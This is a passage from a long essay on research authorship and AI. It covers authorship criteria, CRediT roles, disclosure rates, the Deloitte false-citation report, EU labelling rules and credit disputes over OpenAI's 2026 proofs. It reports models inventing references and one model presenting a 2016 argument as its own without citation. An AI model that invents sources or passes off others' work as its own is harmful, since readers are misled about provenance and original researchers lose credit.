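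Perhaps directing a model should count as a contribution. In many fields a senior author sets the scope of a project, guides it and vouches for it without writing a word. Someone who chooses the question, throws out bad approaches and decides what the results mean does much the same with a model. The comparison is weaker for R, who did none of this. Senior authors also rely on their junior colleagues being answerable too, an assurance R doesn't have about S1.

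Another option is to loosen the criteria. *Perish or Publish Dilemma* discusses a definition by Marcia McNutt and colleagues that merges the first two criteria. A person would qualify by designing the study, handling the data, writing software for the study, or drafting or substantively revising the text, as long as they also approved the paper and accepted accountability. Most orphan papers written by people would then have an author. Someone who rewrote a large part of a model's draft would also qualify, but not someone who only read it.

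I doubt that many papers will actually appear without names on them.

Journals need an author to correspond with, so people are more likely to interpret the first criterion loosely and count writing a prompt as conceiving the study. If the prompt was slight, they are guest authors, and the rule will have encouraged the guest authorship it was meant to prevent.

### The case for naming the model

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required every paper to have an AI first author. In *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers argue that existing rules encourage researchers to hide or minimise what AI did, which makes its role in science harder to study. Their instructions described the AI as "akin to a sole first author", with people as advisers who documented their own part.

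Researchers sent in 315 papers. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete, and the three model reviewers scored the other 253. Human experts then assessed the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48, about 15% of submissions. Of the accepted papers, 27% credited more than one model.

Authors also filled in a form estimating how much of the work AI had done at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. The form had four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

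| Answers on the form | Submitted papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% AI at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Mostly AI at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

People tended to do more in the early stages and to leave more of the analysis and writing to AI. Bianchi and colleagues also conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance than rejected ones, but the evidence for this is thin. The second row of the table hardly changes, and 14.9% of the accepted papers is only about seven, so the drop in the first row could easily be chance. The answers are also the authors' own estimates. Researchers may be tempted to understate what AI did when they submit to ordinary journals, but a conference that admits only AI-led papers gives them a reason to overstate it.

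Human co-authors still had to do the work that requires someone answerable. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions, and Bianchi and colleagues assigned the job of checking references to the humans. "You have to be really careful when working with AI," one participant told Science News (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, 2025). Human co-authors also presented the 14 highlighted papers at the event.

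The organisers have a point that a ban gives researchers a reason to keep quiet, but their own conference suggests that the byline is a poor remedy. Every paper had to list an AI as first author, so the bylines showed almost nothing about how much people had done. The forms were much more informative, despite their faults. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar form, which they could do without changing their definition of an author. Pennock, who would keep agents off the byline and objects even to calling them scientists, also wants researchers to disclose accurately what the agents contributed.

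### Contributors and a guarantor

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that journals replace authors with contributors. Each article would list everyone who had worked on it and what they had done, so readers could judge how much credit each person deserved. Some contributors would also be *guarantors*, who answer for the whole work, including the parts others did. A guarantor would need to have contributed substantially and made an extra effort to check the integrity of the whole.

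Rennie and colleagues designed their proposal for people, but it also suits pipelines well. A model can be listed as a contributor if it did some of the work, while the guarantor must be someone who can answer for the paper. A machine-written paper could therefore have an accurate list of contributors and a person who vouches for it, without anyone pretending that the person did an author's work.

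Kukla's point about large trials is a problem for guarantors, who may be vouching for work that no single person understands. A guarantor could instead make the more modest promise that the fourth ICMJE criterion requires of authors, which is to make sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about the work. This is possible without having checked every part personally. R could promise this about S1 without knowing how S1 works, provided that S1's vendor would cooperate and records of the run existed.

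ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part. This expectation does not cover models, because they are not co-authors, but a guarantor tracing where the 50 mg came from would need the same information about S1, D and C.

Many journals now publish lists of contributions, and some ask for a guarantor, but they have generally kept the byline too. ICMJE encourages such lists because they remove much of the ambiguity about who did what, but notes that they don't settle how much someone has to do to count as an author.

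### The 14 CRediT roles

Free-text lists of contributions are hard to compare. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, gives journals a fixed set of 14 roles, and it became an American national standard in 2022. One person can have several roles, and a journal can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. CRediT describes the work of people, but we can try its roles on the good run of the dosing example.

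| Role | What it covers | In the good run |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall aims | The hospital, by asking the question |
| Methodology | Designing the method | Whoever set up the pipeline |
| Software | Writing and testing code | The vendors and whoever set up the pipeline |
| Validation | Verifying that results can be reproduced | C, roughly |
| Formal analysis | Statistical or computational analysis | None |
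| Investigation | Doing experiments or collecting evidence | S1 and S2 |
| Resources | Supplying materials, computing or other tools | The vendors |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data | None |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first version | D |
| Writing – review & editing | Critical review, comment or revision | R, if R did more than sign |
| Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays | None |
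| Supervision | Oversight and leadership | Unclear |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | The planning model |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money | The hospital |

C's checking doesn't fit neatly into any CRediT role. The nearest is "Validation", but that mainly concerns whether results can be reproduced, while C compares the figures in a draft with their sources. If R then checks C's work, that might be validation, supervision or review, and a reader could not tell which. CRediT also doesn't connect the roles it lists, so a reader can learn that D wrote and C validated, but not whether C validated what D wrote.

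CRediT also has no role for choosing a model or setting its permissions, such as which databases S1 may search and whether C may stop a run. Someone could record these decisions under methodology or resources, but readers could not tell from either label who decided that C's approval was enough to send a summary to R.

The statements may also be wrong. *Less Work, Less Respect*, a study of how authors value different contributions, notes that nobody had shown such declarations to be a reliable way of judging authorship. In 2007, Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues asked corresponding authors at the *Croatian Medical Journal* to declare their contributions twice, and about two-thirds changed at least one answer about their own work. The study covered one journal and predates CRediT, so the rate may differ at other journals and for CRediT statements. Still, people who describe their own work inconsistently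 may well describe a model's work inconsistently too. Software could produce a more reliable record by logging each model's actions as they happen.

### Schemes for recording what AI did

Yana Suchikova and colleagues published the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT) in 2025. Authors select the tasks they delegated to AI from a list of research tasks, such as searching the literature or proofreading. They also name the tool and accept responsibility for the result. "Delegation" is a useful word because it implies that a person handed the task over. The weakness is that the standard declaration includes a statement that the tasks took place under full human supervision, which authors can paste in even if nobody supervised them.

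IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit generates a short statement to attach to a piece of work. The statement records roughly how much AI contributed, whether it edited existing content or made something new, who took the initiative and whether a person reviewed the result. Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz of IBM had earlier surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who gave AI less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions. This is a good reason to ask users what a model did rather than how much credit it deserves, though their estimates of AI's overall share could be biased in the same way.

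Programmers who work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, attach a record to each change. An "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code and takes full responsibility for the change. The kernel's rules forbid AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally make that certification. Elsewhere, some coding tools add a line that names the model as a co-author.

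| | GAIDeT | IBM's statement | Linux kernel labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A research paper | Any piece of work | One change to the code |
| What the AI did | Tasks from a list | Rough share and type of contribution | Only that it assisted |
| Who checked | The authors collectively | Whether a person reviewed it | Reviewers by name, on a separate line |
| Who answers | The authors | Not part of the statement | The person who signed off |

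Of the three schemes, the kernel labels have the least detail about the model and the most about people. After the bad run, the hospital could use them to find someone to call. GAIDeT would be more useful for working out what kind of task went wrong. But all three schemes are built for a person using an assistant, and none has an obvious place to record a model that checks another model, as C does.

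Publishers are working on a common format for disclosing AI use. The trade association STM released a classification of AI uses in manuscripts in September 2025 and is now developing a wider standard with COPE and two scientific bodies, according to its *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) says consultation on a draft "Vancouver Standard" is planned for late 2026 and early 2027.

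### A statement for the good run

A statement for the dosing summary could combine a list of tasks, as in GAIDeT, with named checkers, as in the Linux kernel. Suppose R opened the trial report in the good run and confirmed the 5 mg dose. The hospital could then publish the following, adding the vendor and version of each model.

| Contributor | Contribution | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
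| Operator's named employee | Chose the models, wrote their instructions and set their permissions | Nobody |
| Planning model | Assigned the work | Nobody |
| Search model S1 | Found the key trial and reported the dose as 5 mg | C and R, against the trial report |
| Search model S2 | Found the same trial separately and reported the same dose | C and R, against the trial report |
| Model D | Drafted the summary | C for the figures, R for the whole text |
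| Model C | Compared every figure with its source and found no errors | R, for the dose only |
| Physician R | Read the trial report, confirmed the dose and approved the summary | Nobody |

**Guarantor:** Physician R, who answers for the whole summary and will make sure that someone investigates any question about it.

The statement lists both search models without dividing the credit between them, and it records C's work even though C found nothing to correct. The entries marked "Nobody" are worth printing because they show readers which parts depend on the work of a single person or model.

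Much of the table could have looked the same in the bad run. If the operator had filled in C's line from C's instructions, they would still have written that C compared every figure with its source. R's line would have been harder to fill in, since nobody who read the trial report could honestly have confirmed a dose of 50 mg.

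## Do people disclose what AI did, and what happens when they do?

The hospital's statement for the good run depends on someone filling it in honestly and being willing to publish it. Many journals have asked authors for a simpler statement since 2023, but most authors who use AI appear to say nothing. Their number is hard to estimate because they have not declared their use.

### How much use goes undeclared?

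In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) checked 5,114 highly cited journals for AI policies in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Nearly all of these policies allowed authors to use AI if they disclosed it, and only 27 journals banned it. He and Bu then searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 of them (0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use in that quarter for every one that disclosed it.

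AI use grew equally fast at journals with and without a policy. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one, so the policies don't seem to have prompted much disclosure. But He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have come too late to affect these papers.

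The 0.1% figure is too low to generalize, because He and Bu relied on download links that lead mostly to open-access papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found much higher rates. It also covers subscription articles, including those from Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate AI declaration. Some publishers ask authors about AI use when they submit a paper. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted the answers at 13 JAMA Network journals in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues did the same for 49 BMJ Group journals in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. The highest rates are in computer science, where Mohapatra and Pruthi examined papers from two conferences, EMNLP and ICLR, in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure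 in CS Research* (2026).

| Source | Papers | Declared AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing* | Engineering articles, 2024 | 1.1% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing* | Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
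| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% |

The other half of the comparison, the amount of actual use, is less certain. He and Bu borrowed a method from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. It starts from how often certain words occur in text by people and in text by models, and treats a new batch of papers as a mixture of the two:

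expected frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

The estimate is the value of α that best fits the whole batch. He and Bu applied this method to the adjectives in abstracts. The method cannot identify which papers involved AI, or distinguish text a model wrote from text it only tidied. Liang and colleagues report an error of less than 3.5% in their tests, which is small compared with a ratio of 40 to one.

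A much larger uncertainty is what to count as AI use, and estimates for biomedical papers from 2025 vary widely depending on the answer. Richard She ran a detection tool on thousands of them and found that 12.4% had at least one passage that it classed as AI-written (Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026)). Lena Holzwarth's team instead tracked words that models overuse and estimated that about 77% of papers showed signs of AI help (*Study Finds Over 70% of English Biomedical Papers Use AI-Assisted Writing*). The figure in the headline of Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) covers only papers published in December. Word counts pick up light editing that a detector may miss, but they are a less stable measure. Some of the telltale words became rarer from late 2024, possibly because authors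 told models to avoid them (Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025)).

The 40-to-one ratio doesn't measure how many people broke the rules, because some of the journals had no policy and some publishers exempt light editing. Glynn, a critic whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, wants publishers to end that exemption because nobody can say where light editing stops.

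The journals of the American Association for Cancer Research offer a cleaner test, because they require every author to disclose AI use. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on submissions to these journals (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024 but 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise. Fewer than 25% of the authors who used AI disclosed it, according to a *Nature* report that Price (2025) reproduces in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

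### What the statements leave out

Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists when disclosure was necessary. They thought it mattered most when AI had helped to design the research or when people had been little involved, and much less when AI had polished the prose. Yet authors most often disclose using AI to polish prose and edit code. The respondents also expected authors to take responsibility for the AI's work, but authors did not do so in 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP ones.

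ICLR requires a section on AI use in papers submitted to its 2027 conference. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of these sections and found none where the authors reported using no AI. In 24, the authors had let AI do research work largely on its own, such as running experiments. But many sections were vague, so requiring disclosure does not seem to reliably make it informative. For example, "Assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting the grammar or doing much of the thinking.

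### The price of honesty

Authors may have a good reason not to disclose AI use, because disclosure can make people trust them less. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) compared trust in people who disclosed using AI with trust in people who did not. According to Verdict, its 13 experiments had over 5,000 participants in total. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, though it fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

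Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This should encourage honesty, but only where exposure is likely. If an author would lose *d* in trust by disclosing and *e* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *p*, then staying silent loses *p* × *e* on average. If *e* is twice *d*, a purely self-interested author would disclose only if the chance of exposure was above one half. That chance is probably far lower for an author who only had a few paragraphs polished.

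Other experiments suggest that the penalty depends on what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues summarise several. In some, readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. In others, they objected to the label "AI-generated" mainly when they took it to mean that no person was involved. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues found no penalty for disclosure when they showed machine-learning experts three versions of an abstract: one written by people, one by a model, and one by people with a model's edits. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than did experts who had to guess, and they most often chose the edited version.

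Leysen and colleagues then tested AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside human ones. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six models rate the results. No model's ratings changed significantly when the statement mentioned help with writing, coding or research. Three of the six gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments. In a simulation where one AI reviewer decided alone, these lower ratings led to the rejection of 8 to 18 of every 100 papers that the reviewer would otherwise have accepted. Real conferences use several reviewers, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating. But anyone reporting work from a pipeline like the hospital's would have to make the kind of statement that these three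 models penalised.

### Signing text that feels like someone else's

People also leave AI use undisclosed for reasons other than fear of a penalty. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) describes two studies by Draxler and colleagues, with 30 and 96 participants, of people who used a model to produce personalised text. Participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of what the model wrote, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author either. Personalising the text did not change this pattern, though participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

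Draxler and colleagues also had participants work with ghostwriters who were supposedly human. Participants were more willing to say that these ghostwriters owned the text than that an AI did, but the gap between whom they considered the owner and whom they named as author was even wider than with AI. So a low opinion of machines can't fully explain why people don't name the ghostwriter as an author.

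It may still be part of the explanation, since the knowledge workers in IBM's survey gave AI less credit than they would give a person for the same work. Some of them may think that a program cannot deserve credit, which is a defensible view.

### Deloitte discloses the wrong tool

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review an IT system that enforces the conditions on welfare payments. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and attributed a quotation to a court judgment that did not contain it. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed the false references and alerted the press (Fortune (2025)).

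Deloitte had used AI in two ways. With the department's consent, Deloitte's staff used a set of tools based on ChatGPT, running on the department's own systems, to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, without the department's agreement, they also used ChatGPT and an in-house system called MyAssist to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) traced the false citations to the second use. It wrote that its staff had reviewed the output but had not caught every error.

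Deloitte also claimed in this letter that it had told the client what caused the errors. In correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, a senior official replied that "at no point" had anyone told the department that AI was the cause. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September.

The revised report, which the department published on 3 October, disclosed only the use of AI for code analysis, which the client had approved and which Deloitte had not blamed for the false citations. The disclosure was accurate but incomplete. Anyone who knew about the errors and read that Deloitte had used "Azure OpenAI GPT-4o" would naturally have attributed them to the code analysis. Readers could not tell the two uses of AI apart by the model's name, because MyAssist also ran partly on GPT-4o.

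Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to Senate evidence cited in The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). On 14 October Deloitte's chief executive apologised and took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to correct the report again in February 2026 (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

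### What the EU requires people to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate so that software can recognise it as artificial, for instance with signed content credentials. A 2026 amendment gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August (Addleshaw Goddard (2026)). Organisations that use AI systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

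A code of practice sets out practical steps for meeting these duties (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

The rule on text does not require a visible label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has been through human review or editorial control. An EU hospital that kept the dosing summary for its own staff would not need the label, because it would not be informing the public. If the hospital put the summary on its website, R's review and the hospital's editorial responsibility would probably exempt the summary. In the bad run, R's signature could therefore exempt a summary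 that R had barely read, although a regulator might not accept a signature alone as a review.

Even if the hospital added an "AI-generated" label, it would be the same in both runs. That label is useful on a fake video, where viewers mainly need to know whether the event happened, but someone about to prescribe a drug needs to know where the dose came from and whether anyone compared it with the trial report. The label doesn't identify S1, which misread the dose, or C, which passed it.

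### Four ways to disclose the dosing summary

The hospital could say nothing, add a general label, publish a statement of who or what did each task, or keep a detailed record for anyone entitled to ask for it.

| Option | What a reader learns | What it costs the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing | Nothing at first, but more trust than honesty would have cost if someone exposes it |
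| General label | AI was involved somewhere | Almost no work, but some trust, especially if readers assume that no person was involved |
| Role-by-role statement | Which component did each task, and who or what checked it | Time, possibly more trust, and a written claim that may prove false |
| Record on request | Nothing until they ask, then potentially every step | Storage, the risk of revealing confidential material, and evidence that others could use against the hospital |

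The general label serves careful users of AI badly. Someone who used a model only to fix grammar loses as much trust as if the model had done everything, and readers learn almost nothing. A role-by-role statement, using either the CRediT roles or a list of delegated tasks, lets that person explain how little the model did. Such a statement is less comfortable for the hospital, which would have to admit that models did nearly all the work.

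The hospital would lose some trust that it should not have had. If R never opened the trial report, readers should be more doubtful about the dose. The penalty is unfair only where people have checked the AI's work as carefully as they would have checked a colleague's, which is a reason to include the checks in the statement.

A record available on request can answer far more questions, but a doctor who doesn't know that models wrote the summary has no reason to ask for it. Such records work better where a contract requires them. Australia's Department of Finance has changed its consulting contract templates so that suppliers may use only AI systems the client approves, must check the output, and must keep detailed records of how they use the systems. After false citations turned up in two government reports, Newfoundland and Labrador began requiring companies bidding for public work to say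 whether they intend to use AI, and the province can audit that use (CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026)).

A short role-by-role statement backed by a fuller record seems best for the hospital. An experiment with news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), gives this some support. About two-thirds of the participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted more detail available on demand. Trust fell only with the detailed version, so the hospital should expect to lose some trust by being open. But readers who saw a disclosure also checked sources more often, especially when it was detailed. A doctor who checked the source behind the hospital's statement would open the trial report and find that the dose was 5 mg.

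## Who gets credit when thousands of agents build on other people's work?

The hospital's statement for the good run lists every model and person that worked on the dosing summary, but not the researchers who ran the drug trial. They had no part in the pipeline, yet the summary depends on their work more than on any of the models. Normally, citing the trial report would give them enough credit. In 2026, though, AI companies published a series of mathematical proofs that built on other people's work, and mathematicians complained that the companies had cited it badly or not at all. In the most famous case, a mathematician also asked whether a company had benefited from work he had not yet published.

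### The Navier–Stokes proof by date

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speeds grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem includes versions with and without a smooth outside force on the fluid, and proving blowup with such a force is enough to settle it.

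Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to the 2021 doctoral dissertation of Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose adviser was Diego Córdoba. Most specialists were looking for blowup with computer simulations. Martínez-Zoroa instead combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. By 2023, he and Córdoba had made this method work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the force driving their fluid was rough, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

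Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, tried to make the force smooth. They worked privately for about a year, without official backing from either employer, and used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) and The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

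| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Confirm the proof with a computer check | |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | Asks for details and offers computing power |
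| 5 September | | Its agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI's researchers | Completes its computer check and learns that the pair have solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes |
| 7 September | Publish their results just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof about 12 hours later |

The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

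It is less clear how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote to Alpöge that a model had produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own account describes a good deal of management by its staff, who gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and also set them some easier problems. When nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff then used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

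Bubeck says that nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both descriptions can be true if "input" means mathematical ideas. But under the CRediT roles, the staff's management would count as conceptualization, supervision and project administration. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and models produced it together.

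### What Buckmaster alleges and OpenAI denies

Buckmaster says that during their talks, Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's version alongside Buckmaster's. Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologised for the career remark, which he says he retracted on the spot. He also says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Bubeck and the team had "acted with integrity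 and generosity throughout". By mid-September no independent inquiry had resolved the disagreement.

Both sides agree that OpenAI offered Buckmaster a paper on Navier–Stokes and he turned it down. He had not found the proof, so putting his name first would have come close to guest authorship. It would not have been ghostwriting of the kind Wyeth paid for, because Buckmaster would have done the rewriting and, by his own account, would have acknowledged the model. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck had offered even more, promising the pair all the "academic accolades". He sent it when OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes first.

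### Copying, influence and missing citations

Public argument about the case has mixed up three claims: that OpenAI copied a result, that rumours or the pair's prompts influenced its work, and that it gave too little credit to published research. Each claim needs different evidence, and OpenAI holds only some of that evidence.

| Claim | What would confirm or refute it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
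| OpenAI copied the pair's result | A comparison of OpenAI's proofs with the pair's earlier drafts | The proofs are public. The pair have the drafts, and OpenAI may have copies from Codex |
| Rumours influenced OpenAI's approach | Dated prompts, staff messages and agents' logs | OpenAI, and whoever passed on the rumours |
| The pair's prompts influenced the model | The accounts and settings the pair used, and records of the training data | The pair for the settings, OpenAI for the data |
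| OpenAI under-cited published work | OpenAI's papers and announcements, read beside the earlier papers | Anyone |

Copying is the least plausible. Buckmaster has not alleged it, and the pair had no Navier–Stokes solution to copy. They had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations. For the Euler equations, the two sides proved different theorems, since OpenAI's fluid blows up without the outside force that the pair's needs. OpenAI says the proofs also differ significantly, which specialists can check.

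Rumours had some influence, because OpenAI says they prompted the whole effort. Even a bare rumour of success is useful, as it suggests that a problem is worth millions of dollars of computing. It is unclear whether the rumours also revealed the method. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's proof used a smooth force, which he says almost nobody else was trying. OpenAI replies that it gave the forced and unforced versions, both of which are in the official problem, to separate groups. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa without any tip. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The agents' logs would reveal more about where the approach came from, but OpenAI had not released them in full by mid-September.

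It is harder to establish whether the pair's prompts contributed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI said on 8 September that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it later said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the pair's roughly year-long project, and OpenAI did not publish the materials behind its investigation.

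Buckmaster and Alpöge could narrow the question by publishing which products and plans they used, so that outsiders would at least know whether their drafts were eligible for training. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what enterprise customers type, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out.

The complaint about citations can be checked without private records. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea behind his results and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The main text of OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa, though it names Buckmaster, Alpöge and a mathematician who worked on the equations in 1934. A technical paper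 can cite people whom the announcement omits, but far more people read the announcement.

### Earlier work behind sphere packing and Yang–Mills

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint a month earlier. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results produced by its model Astra, including tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which are groups that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. The initial press release said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

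Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, disagreed. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, which the model had presented as its own. Miller calls the omission deliberate and says it points to research misconduct. Anyone can check the omission by comparing the proof with the 2016 paper. Intent is harder to establish, because a model can reproduce an argument without its operator knowing where it came from. But that excuse gets weaker each time, because a company that knows its model does this can search for earlier work before publishing.

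The proof about groups combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom, who called the new result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for omitting them. OpenAI later corrected the press release. Thom and his co-authors were missing from the public account of the proof, whereas in the other case Miller and the collaborator were missing from the argument itself.

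In the autumn OpenAI submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe nuclear forces, exists as a mathematical object. It gave the material to five outside experts, who checked whether the proof was right and who deserved credit. The committee accepted the proof but found that the earlier work behind it "is not properly credited" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Their statement did not name the people who should have been credited.

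The committee also withheld the proof while it worked, which frustrated mathematicians for weeks (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Douglas and colleagues defend a short delay because it lets reviewers publish a proof together with an account of its shortcomings. But they concede that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and on 25 November they released everything they still held. Missing credit is easier to correct before the announcement spreads widely, but the people most likely to recognise their own ideas in a proof cannot do so until they see it.

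### Why a computer check cannot settle credit

Most of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author states a theorem formally and derives it in small steps, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as stated is correct, and a reader does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

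People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they care about. Douglas and colleagues spent part of November comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

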